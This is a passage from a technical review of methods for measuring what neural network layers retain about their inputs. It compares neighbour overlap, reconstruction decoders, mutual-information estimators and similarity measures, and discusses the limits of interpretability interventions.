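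Training on completely random labels changed the hidden layer. Umar and colleagues trained single hidden layers on MNIST and compared them with random features, the activations of a layer whose weights stay random. Layers trained on correct labels and random features predicted each other's neighbours about equally well. With 20 or 30 parameters per training image and large enough training sets, layers trained on random labels predicted the random features' neighbours less well than the random features predicted theirs. With about five parameters per image, there was no clear difference. A classifier trained on correct labels was also more accurate with random features than with the layer trained on random labels.

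This comparison comes close to measuring input overlap, because a very wide random layer roughly preserves the order of distances between input vectors of similar length. It suggests that a network trained on random labels keeps fewer of the input's nearest neighbours than an untrained network does. However, random features aren't the raw input, and MNIST image vectors vary in length, so a direct measurement could give a different result.

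*Depth and Representation in Vision Models* (2022) found a similar effect by reconstructing images from individual layers. One of its networks was a ResNet50 trained on 10,000 images of random noise, each with one of 100 random labels. Images reconstructed from two of this network's middle stages were noticeably less clear than those from the same stages of an untrained network or one trained on ImageNet. Because both the images and the labels were random, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

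## Comparison with reconstruction and mutual-information estimates

Overlap uses only distances, so it gives indirect evidence about whether a layer keeps the input. A more direct test is to try to get the input back. Reconstruction does this in four steps:

1. Run many inputs through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and store one layer's representations.
2. Train a second model, the decoder, to predict each input from its representation.
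3. Apply the decoder to inputs that it has not seen.
4. Score the error, usually as R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the inputs).

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always answering with the average input.

### Recovering what each layer receives

Spiridonov and colleagues applied this method to nine networks trained on ImageNet. At each convolution, they reconstructed the layer's input from its output, rather than the original photograph from a deep layer. A convolutional filter processes one small patch at a time, so they took one patch per image, using 40,000 images to fit the decoder and 8,000 to test it. With C input channels and K × K filters, a patch has CK² values, which the layer turns into one value per filter. The main decoder was linear.

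Across the layers with filters wider than one position, R² fell from near 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and DenseNet121. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

Depth predicts these scores less consistently than effective compression does. To compute effective compression, Spiridonov and colleagues count the directions needed to explain 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, and divide by the number of filters. A value of 7 means that the patches vary in seven times as many directions as the layer has outputs. In the eight networks with enough layers to test, the rank correlation between effective compression and R² was between −0.55 and −0.91. For depth it was −0.97 in VGG16, which repeats one type of layer, but only −0.28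 in ResNet50 and −0.18 in MobileNetV2, which alternate between types. Four ResNet50 layers with identical dimensions show the difference:

| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones raised R² in 10 of 13 networks (the nine above and four trained on CIFAR images), but the average change was never larger than about 0.1. Most of the fall in R² therefore comes from the shape of the layers and the patches they receive.

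### Why these scores don't describe the original image

A late layer can score high because little information was left for it to lose. In a VGG16 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, R² in the last convolution was 0.98, compared with 0.75 in one trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. For ResNet18 the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. Random weights gave almost the same differences, so the differences come from the patches the layers receive. Training on ten classes probably leaves patches that vary in fewer directions and are therefore easier to reconstruct, though this does not necessarily make the photograph easier to recover.

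A low score doesn't prove that a layer loses information either. The first convolution of LeNet-5 turns each patch of 25 pixels into about six values, too few to determine an arbitrary patch. But neighbouring patches overlap, so a decoder that uses the output at every position can normally recover the whole image, as described earlier.

R² also gives more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a patch varies in two independent directions, one with 99% of the variance and the other with 1%. A layer that keeps only the first scores 0.99, and one that keeps only the second scores 0.01. Yet the two layers carry the same number of bits if they encode their directions with the same relative precision.

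Spiridonov and colleagues found such reversals in a model where they could compute both quantities exactly. They treated the patches as Gaussian, with correlations measured in four ResNet18 layers, and added noise to the output. In the three layers after the first, the trained filters carried less mutual information than random ones at every noise level (206 bits against 261 in one case), but in two of these layers the trained filters had the higher R² when the noise was low.

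### Decoders that generate images

Most methods that reconstruct whole images also minimize squared error, which produces blurred pictures when a representation is compatible with several inputs. If a digit could be in either of two places, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two images, which shows a faint digit in each place.

Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, instead used a decoder that generates complete images. The decoder, PixelCNN++, generates an image one pixel at a time, sampling each value from a probability distribution that depends on the earlier pixels and the layer's representation. Repeated sampling from one representation gives a set of images that could have produced it. If a feature varies among these images, the decoder could not read it from the layer.

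They inverted small classifiers with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Images drawn from the first convolutional layer were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Those from the second kept positions, styles and colours, but varied in fine detail. For CIFAR-10, the images varied much more after the fully connected layer, though colours and the structure of objects were still recognisable. For MNIST, even the ten class scores preserved the slant and style of the digit.

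In another test, they placed distorted digits on a larger canvas and compared two versions of a classifier, one of which kept only each filter's largest response across the image. Images drawn from this version showed the digit in different places but with its original style and rotation. The squared-error decoder produced only a blur, which did not reveal that style and rotation had survived. The estimated information loss was about 4.5 nats, equivalent to choosing among 90 equally likely positions.

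*What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (Darlow and Storkey, 2020) used the same kind of decoder on a 21-layer ResNet trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. At the end of training, the images the decoder generated from late layers showed cars and trucks in different colours from the originals, and horses against different backgrounds. Some detail irrelevant to the class survived, such as the trees behind one truck.

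The amount of information lost was a poor guide to how much the images visibly changed. Of the three layers Darlow and Storkey report, the earliest lost the most from its peak during training, 267 nats, but the images drawn from it changed only in overall hue and colour. Nash and colleagues similarly found the largest loss between the two convolutional layers, where the images looked much the same. Both results make sense if much of the information in a photograph is fine pixel detail. Without access to any layer, Darlow and Storkey's decoder needed about 11,000 bits per image, so the loss of 267 nats (385 bits) is under 4% of the total.

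### Detail that the decoder supplies

A sharp, plausible reconstruction is weak evidence that a layer kept the details the reconstruction shows. Even if the layer keeps only the fact that a photograph shows a horse, a decoder trained on many photographs can draw a detailed horse on grass, because it has learned what horses and their surroundings usually look like. Spiridonov and colleagues give this as a reason for reconstructing patches layer by layer.

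Drawing several images from the decoder for the same input exposes some of the details it invents, since these tend to vary between draws. But if almost every horse in the training data stands on grass, grass will appear in every draw whether or not the layer encodes it. One check is to use photographs that break the pattern, such as a horse on a beach. If the draws show sand, the decoder must have got that from the layer.

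The probabilities that the decoder assigns to the true image are more informative than the pictures. If q(x|t) is the probability of input x given representation t, then

I(X;T) ≥ H(X) + ⟨log q(x|t)⟩,

where the average is over unseen images. H(X) is the same for every layer, so it cancels when two layers are compared. The decoder's general knowledge of images therefore doesn't inflate this bound, as it can the pictures.

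However, this is only a lower bound, and the gap depends on how well the decoder reads the layer. A fall in the bound can mean that information has disappeared or that it has become harder to decode. If a network gives every image in the dataset its own representation, only the second explanation is possible. Darlow and Storkey accept that their method essentially estimates usable information. They also found that the bound fell late in training for an autoencoder, even though its task does not reward ignoring any part of the image. They stopped training each decoder after about 15 days on one graphics processor, while it was still improving.

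### The information bottleneck dispute

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from information bottleneck theory. According to the theory, a good representation T keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards everything else about the input X. Formally, it minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y),

where β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked each hidden layer's mutual information with the input and with the label during training. Their networks had up to seven tanh layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and sorted 4,096 input patterns into two classes. To get finite values that could change, they divided each neuron's range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins and used only the bin numbers. They reported a short phase in which information about the label rose, then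 a much longer one in which information about the input fell. They believed this second phase, compression, was largely responsible for the networks' ability to handle new data.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same fall in information about the input with tanh. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, this information rose in the ReLU layers and never fell. They got similar results on MNIST with an estimator that doesn't use bins. Some networks also generalised well without compressing.

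The binning explains the difference. As weights grow during training, the outputs of tanh neurons saturate near −1 or 1. The last of the 30 bins runs from 0.933 to 1, so the estimate treats tanh(2), which is 0.964, and tanh(5), which is 0.9999, as the same value, even though they remain distinct in the network. With very large weights, almost every output falls into one of the two end bins, and the estimate for a single neuron drops to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs spread over more bins as the weights grow.

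Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned estimates in earlier studies of deterministic networks had measured clustering. They trained the same kind of tanh network with a little Gaussian noise added to every hidden neuron, which made the mutual information finite, so that they could estimate it rigorously. It rose as the representations spread out, then fell as those of the same class clustered together, and the binned estimate followed the same course. When they added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the clusters and the compression both disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without it.

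This conclusion seems to conflict with the finding by Adilova and her co-authors that tighter clusters can coincide with more information. The type of noise may explain the difference. Goldfeld and colleagues used noise of fixed size, so moving two representations closer together makes them harder to distinguish. If the noise is learned, it can shrink along with the clusters and leave the representations distinguishable.

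### Compression in networks that do merge inputs

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided added noise and arbitrary bins by training 375 networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1. Different inputs can then produce the same pattern, and the mutual information between the input and a layer is the entropy of the layer's patterns. In a large majority of experiments, the layers ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. One network trained on MNIST ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that it had almost reduced the digits to one pattern per class. Networks with more compressed layers were not consistently more accurate on new data.

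These networks did discard information, but their neurons are far coarser than those of ordinary networks. Even here, the sample size limits the measurement, because the estimate for N inputs cannot exceed log₂ N, which it reaches when every input has its own pattern. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that 10,000 images are enough for layers of up to about ten neurons. Goldfeld and colleagues had met this limit in a convolutional network for MNIST, where the estimate stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron. The clusters that the binned estimate missed were still visible in the distances between representations.

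In ordinary ReLU networks, the information that decoders can recover rises and then falls during training, much like the pattern that started the dispute. Nash and colleagues saw their lower bound rise and then fall during training on MNIST. Schneider and Prabhushankar, in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, retrained a decoder at successive stages of the network's training. The reconstruction error was almost constant at first, then fell, then rose. This pattern was clearest near the output and not noticeable near the input. Both results depend on what these decoders could recover, so the mutual information itself may have stayed constant.

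### Estimating mutual information from neighbours

Some estimators of mutual information also use nearest neighbours, but they are not overlap scores. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published the best-known one, KSG, in 2004. Applied to an input and a layer, it works as follows:

1. Define the distance between two inputs as the larger of their distance in the input space and their distance in the layer.
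2. For each input, find the distance ε to its kth nearest neighbour by this definition.
3. Count the other inputs closer than ε in the input space, n_x, and in the layer, n_t.
4. Compute I ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1)⟩, where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm.

If the two spaces are unrelated, ε must be large for k inputs to lie within it in both. Many inputs then lie within ε in each space separately, and the estimate is near zero. If the layer copies the input exactly, the count in each space is k − 1 and the estimate is ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 10,000 inputs and k = 3, that is 8.3 nats, although the true value for continuous inputs is infinite.

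KSG shares a weakness with overlap. Because it uses only distances, its estimate for the encrypted photographs would be close to zero. Unlike overlap, KSG also depends on the relative scale of the two spaces. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by a million leaves every neighbour list unchanged, but it makes ε so large that every input lies within ε of every other in the input space, and the KSG estimate drops to zero. Analysts therefore need to put the two spaces on a similar scale before using KSG.

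*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares KSG with other estimators on 75 small networks and three datasets. It measures information about the label, so it does not directly measure how much of the input survives. Its own estimator uses the regions into which a ReLU network divides its input space, recording which neurons are active for each input and computing how much this pattern reveals about the label. Across the 75 networks, its estimates correlated at 0.91 with binning, 0.92 with a clustering method and 0.89 with KSG. Part of this agreement comes from pooling datasets whose labels contain very different amounts of information, from 0.95 to 3.3 bits.

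The estimators differed more from layer to layer. On MNIST, the region-based estimate rose from about 0.95 bits in the first layer to 2.0 in the third, and the binning and clustering estimates rose too. The KSG estimate stayed between 2.7 and 2.8 bits. By the data-processing inequality, a layer's true information about the label cannot rise with depth. The rise in the binned estimates must therefore reflect classes becoming easier to separate coarsely, much as a rise in label overlap does. The region-based estimate can legitimately rise, because it includes the activity patterns of all earlier layers. But when almost every input has its own region, it approaches its maximum, the entropy of the labels, whatever the network has learned.

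Some newer estimators train a neural network to tell matching pairs, such as an input and its own representation, from mismatched ones. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) adds a bias correction and checks for an inadequate network or too small a sample. In a test on noisy pairs of MNIST digits with a true mutual information of 3.3 bits, the checks suggested that the method would underestimate this value with fewer than about 4,000 samples.

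### The methods side by side

| Method | What it measures | Main assumption | Cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood overlap | Whether close inputs stay close | Distances are meaningful in both spaces | Distances between all pairs, no training | Falls under reversible stretching, and can miss deleted detail |
| Patch reconstruction | Variance of a layer's own input that a decoder recovers | The decoder suits the layer | One linear fit per layer | Ignores overlapping patches and favours high-variance directions |
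| Whole-image decoder with squared error | How close the decoder's best guess is to the input | The decoder is strong enough | One trained network per layer | Blurs ambiguous detail and can fill in typical detail |
| Generative decoder | A lower bound on mutual information, up to a constant | The decoder's probabilities are accurate | Up to 15 days on one processor per measurement | Underestimates what is hard to decode, and its pictures can contain invented detail |
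| Binned mutual information | Entropy of rounded activations | The bins match distinctions that matter | Low | Tracks clustering, and reaches a ceiling in wide layers |
| Mutual information with added noise | What can be distinguished despite the noise | The noise is part of the network | Millions of samples even for small layers | Depends on the noise, and becomes impractical in wide layers |
| KSG | Mutual information, from neighbour counts | Density is nearly constant within a neighbourhood | Distances between all pairs | Depends on relative scale, and misses scrambled information |
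| Trained neural estimator | Mutual information, from matched and mismatched pairs | The network and sample are large enough | One trained network per estimate | Underestimates when either is too small |

### Agreement and disagreement with overlap

The simple cases from earlier sections show how overlap, R² and mutual information come apart:

| What the layer does | Overlap | R² | Information lost |
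|---|---|---|---|
| Stretches one axis of a plane tenfold | 0.39 | 1 | None |
| Deletes a coordinate with 0.5% of the variance | Close to 1 | 0.995 | All that only this coordinate carried |
| Replaces x with \|x\|, for x between −1 and 1 | About 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Encrypts with a fixed key | Chance level | 1 with the key, about 0 without | None |

Overlap and R² both understate the loss of the thin coordinate, because it contributes little to distances or to variance. Stretching an axis lowers overlap but not R², because a linear decoder can undo the stretch. In the folded case, x and −x are equally likely, so the guess with the smallest squared error is 0 and no decoder can achieve an R² above 0. A generative decoder would return x half the time and −x the other half, showing that only the sign is missing.

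In trained classifiers, the methods agree best near the output, where photographs keep few of their pixel neighbours, generated images vary more, and reconstruction error rises late in training. They disagree in the early layers. The first convolution of LeNet-5 separates 68% of neighbouring pairs of digits, yet Nash and colleagues could generate almost perfect copies of digits from the first convolutional layer of a similar network. ResNet152 has lost practically all pixel neighbours by layer 34. Prompts can still be recovered from language models in which the prompts' neighbours have changed completely.

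A low overlap in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that a decoder would fail to reconstruct the input. It is hard to quantify how weak, because none of these studies computed both input overlap and a reconstruction score for the same layer.

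## From neighbour overlap to claims about what a model encodes

Researchers rarely measure neighbour overlap for its own sake. They want to know whether a model has kept some property of its inputs, such as the subject of a photograph or the topic of a text. Getting from the measurement to that conclusion takes four steps:

1. Inputs that were neighbours at the start are still neighbours in the layer.
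2. So the property that made them similar is present in the layer.
3. So the model represents that property.
4. So the model uses it.

Only the first statement is a measurement. Each later one can be false even if the one before it is true.

### Which property the neighbours share

The analyst has to work out what neighbouring inputs have in common, and the obvious guess can be wrong. For example, many neighbours of the text about ice climbing had an invitation to follow someone on Twitter in common, rather than a topic.

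Properties that occur together cause the same problem. If every cow in a collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, a layer that encodes only the background will still place the cows near each other. Photographs that break this pattern, such as one of a cow on sand, can reveal the problem, as with the horse on a beach.

Even a correct guess covers only properties that noticeably affect distances. As the thin-coordinate example showed, a layer can delete a detail without changing which points are nearest neighbours.

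### Features of the activations or of the model

A property can be present in a layer even if the model has learned nothing about it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, used only a linear decoder to read one feature of the input with at least 98% accuracy from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network, because the random weights had preserved that feature.

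Some critics of interpretability research argue more broadly that methods which study only activations find features of the activations, not of the model, because activations inherit structure from the data. For example, suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but a network treats x and y as unrelated numbers. If its first layer only rotates the plane, the same curve appears in the layer and every input keeps its neighbours. The overlap is 1, although none of the network's computations use the curve.

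In another example, ten neurons together approximate x². The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, which is about 9 for both x = 3 and x = −3. The ten activations for 3 and −3 can still be far apart, so the nearest neighbours can preserve the sign of x even though nothing after this layer depends on it. The distances between activations don't show which differences affect the next layer, because that depends on its weights.

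Defenders of activation-based methods reply that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain everything the later layers need for the prediction. They add that an analyst can check whether a feature matters by changing it and seeing whether the output changes. Some also argue that a description can be useful even if it doesn't divide things up as the model does. An analyst who finds a feature for "red square" where the model handles colour and shape separately has still learned something about the layer.

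The critics answer that anyone who has to look at later layers to find the right features has conceded their point, though they accept that their examples don't prove activation-based methods hopeless. The criticism applies fully to neighbour overlap, which uses no information about later layers.

Part of this disagreement concerns the word "represent". In their 2024 experiments, Lampinen and co-authors defined a feature's representation as any part of the activity that the feature's value predicts. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. The feature must be reliably decodable, and changing the activity must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. By this definition, distances alone cannot show that a model represents a feature.

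### A neuron that nothing reads

Under the weaker definition, a model can represent a property without using it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They then imagine adding one neuron to a layer, with the value −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. Because the neuron has no outgoing weights, the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

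But the extra neuron affects distances. If its values were −1,000 and 1,000, the nearest neighbours of almost every sentence would have a subject of the same gender, and the outputs would not change.

Conversely, a system could use a property at every step even though a simple decoder could recover nothing about it from the system's internal states. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this could happen in a system built on homomorphic encryption, which makes it possible to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Distances between the internal states would be equally uninformative. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, which may be one reason why networks tend to learn more readable formats.

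### How strong features dominate distances

Few real neurons are completely inert, but networks can give very different amounts of variance to features that matter equally for their outputs. In their 2024 paper, Lampinen and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that received 32 binary inputs and had to report two features:

- **The easy feature** was the value of one input.
- **The hard feature** was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

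The networks learned to output both features perfectly on new data. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the second-to-last layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it.

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, and the gap narrowed when the researchers taught the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity. For example, it can compute whether exactly one of X and Y is true by combining "X or Y" with "not both", or by combining "X but not Y" with "Y but not X". The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs.

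Features also accounted for less variance when they were rare in the training data or when a transformer had to report them later in its output. The bias doesn't always favour easy features, so an analyst can't correct for it by assuming that the features with less variance are the harder ones. When networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, the feature with the most variance was colour, the easiest, in ordinary convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, in ResNets.

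This affects comparisons between networks. Lampinen and her co-authors used representational similarity analysis, which correlates the pairwise distances in one network with those in another. They found that two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

Neither paper measured neighbour overlap, but a simple model shows when the bias would affect it. Suppose a layer encodes several strong features, each as an independent Gaussian coordinate with variance 1, and one weak yes-or-no feature with variance 0.1. This is the same ratio of ten to one as in the experiment. Two inputs that differ in the weak feature are further apart by 0.4 in squared distance. With 10,000 inputs and k = 10, the share of a typical input's neighbours that have the same value of the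 weak feature is roughly:

| Number of strong features | Share of neighbours that agree on the weak feature |
|---|---|
| 3 | nearly 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.56 |

The chance level is 0.5. With few strong features, the nearest neighbours are so close that a difference of 0.4 in the weak feature keeps an input off the list, but with 20 strong features, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the weak feature hardly affects which inputs are listed. A network could therefore rely on the weak feature for half of its outputs, and the neighbour lists would barely reflect it.

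Lampinen and colleagues saw something similar with t-SNE, a method for drawing two-dimensional maps of data, designed to keep neighbours together. With one easy feature, the hard feature was somewhat easier to see on these maps than on a plot of the two directions with the most variance. After they added enough easy features, the hard feature became difficult to find on these maps too.

Whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, is not a simple remedy because it would also amplify directions that are irrelevant to the network's behaviour. The follow-up paper notes that the network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its second-to-last layer.

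### Do similarity measures track what networks do?

A good measure of similarity should respond to changes that affect a network's behaviour and ignore changes that don't. In *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) built tests from this principle and used them to compare centered kernel alignment (CKA), three versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for matching directions in two layers, and the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation. They did not test a neighbour measure.

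To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the weakest. These components are the directions along which the layer's representations vary. They also trained a linear classifier on the layer to recognise the sentiment of sentences, which was 80% accurate before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two networks trained from different random seeds.

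| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change was detectable | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 55% | 75% |

CKA did not detect a large loss of decodable information, because a few high-variance directions dominate its score. Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive to such losses, but it was also too sensitive to random seed. It rated the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in seed as less similar to each other than a seventh layer was to any other layer of its own model.

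*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark, tested 24 measures on image, language and graph networks. Three of them use neighbours: the Jaccard index, a score that also considers the order of shared neighbours, and one that compares each input's similarities to its neighbours. Across all tests, the Jaccard index was the best choice for image models, and neighbour measures also did well for graphs. CKA ranked first for language models.

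The results behind the averages differ widely between tests. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. The first two rows are rank correlations, signed so that a good measure scores high. The next three show how well a measure separates groups of networks trained in different ways, where 1 is perfect separation. The last is the correlation between how similar two layers are and how close they are in the network.

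| Test | BERT, Jaccard | BERT, CKA | ResNet18, Jaccard | ResNet18, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Difference in outputs | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Correct or random labels | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on planted shortcuts | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amount of data augmentation | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

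For ResNet18, neighbour overlap distinguishes networks trained on correct labels from those trained on random labels, but it barely indicates which of two similarly trained networks is more accurate. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report the same for three other image networks, where the correlations for the Jaccard index lie between −0.22 and 0.07.

They also returned to the hardest of Ding's tests, which measures whether similarity between networks predicts how well the networks handle unusual sentences. A new measure that combines several layers raised the best rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.41 for sentences with antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for sentences with numbers. These correlations are still modest, and they again left neighbour measures out of the comparison.

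These benchmarks mostly compare the last hidden layers of different networks, so they don't validate input overlap. But they show that, for the same networks, overlap can track some differences in behaviour and miss others.

Model stitching, another way to compare two networks, connects the early layers of one to the later layers of the other, sometimes through a small adapter. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes it as a common test of functional similarity. If the combined network works well, the two layers hold comparable information for the task, even if their neighbour lists differ.

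### Changing the property and watching the output

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by changing that property inside the network. Lampinen and colleagues estimated the average difference between representations with and without each of their two features, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without changing any answers about the hard one, and vice versa. The hard feature needed a smaller change because it occupied less variance, but it controlled its own output just as completely.

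A similar test can strengthen a claim based on overlap:

1. Find the direction in the layer that best separates inputs with the property from inputs without it.
2. Give every representation the same value along this direction.
3. Recompute the overlap. If it falls, the property had helped to keep neighbours together.
4. Run the later layers on the altered representations and compare the outputs with the original ones.
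5. Repeat the procedure with random directions that have the same variance.

If the overlap falls but the outputs stay the same, the neighbours probably reflected something that the later layers don't use for these inputs. If the outputs change as the property predicts, and random directions don't have this effect, the analyst has evidence that the model uses the property, which overlap alone can't provide.

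Unchanged outputs are weaker evidence, because the layer may encode the same property in other directions. Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a strong intervention can overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output, so the analyst may mistake one mechanism for the only one. They add that researchers tend to use tools that favour high-variance features when choosing what to change, and may never test the low-variance ones.

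A successful intervention can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that replacing part of a representation can have the intended effect on the output by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

### Maps that can find anything

More ambitious studies test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They fit a reversible map that translates a layer's activations into the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable with its value from another input, translate the result back into activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

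Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under fairly mild conditions, mainly that every input has its own representation in every layer, for any network and any algorithm for its task, some reversible map makes the two match perfectly. A sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table, assigning each input whatever value the algorithm requires.

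Their experiments show that training can find such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The maps reached almost perfect scores on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Scores were low when the test sentences contained names that the maps had not been trained on. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore an important safeguard.

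A powerful decoder poses a similar problem, because it may compute a feature itself rather than extract it from the layer. Neighbour overlap avoids this particular error because it doesn't fit a decoder, although the analyst still chooses the distance measures.

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction seemed to have little downside at the time. But linear maps can still find features that the model doesn't use, as the gender neuron shows.

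Suppose another direction in the same layer encodes number, with −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural, and the model uses it to choose the verb. A linear map can define a new variable along the diagonal between gender and number. We then replace this variable's value in a sentence about a man with its value from a sentence about a woman. The two sentences differ by 2 in gender but not in number. The replacement splits this difference equally between the two coordinates, raising each by 1. Number goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the verb changes from "is" to "are". The test suggests that the model uses the subject's gender to choose the verb, although no part of the model uses the gender neuron.

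*Parasite Features* gives such combinations their name, and Sutter and colleagues found them in trained language models, in both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the constructed example, a simpler intervention exposes the error, because setting the gender neuron to zero does not change the output. In a real network, the direction that separates the inputs may have some effect on the output, so the result of removing it may be less clear.
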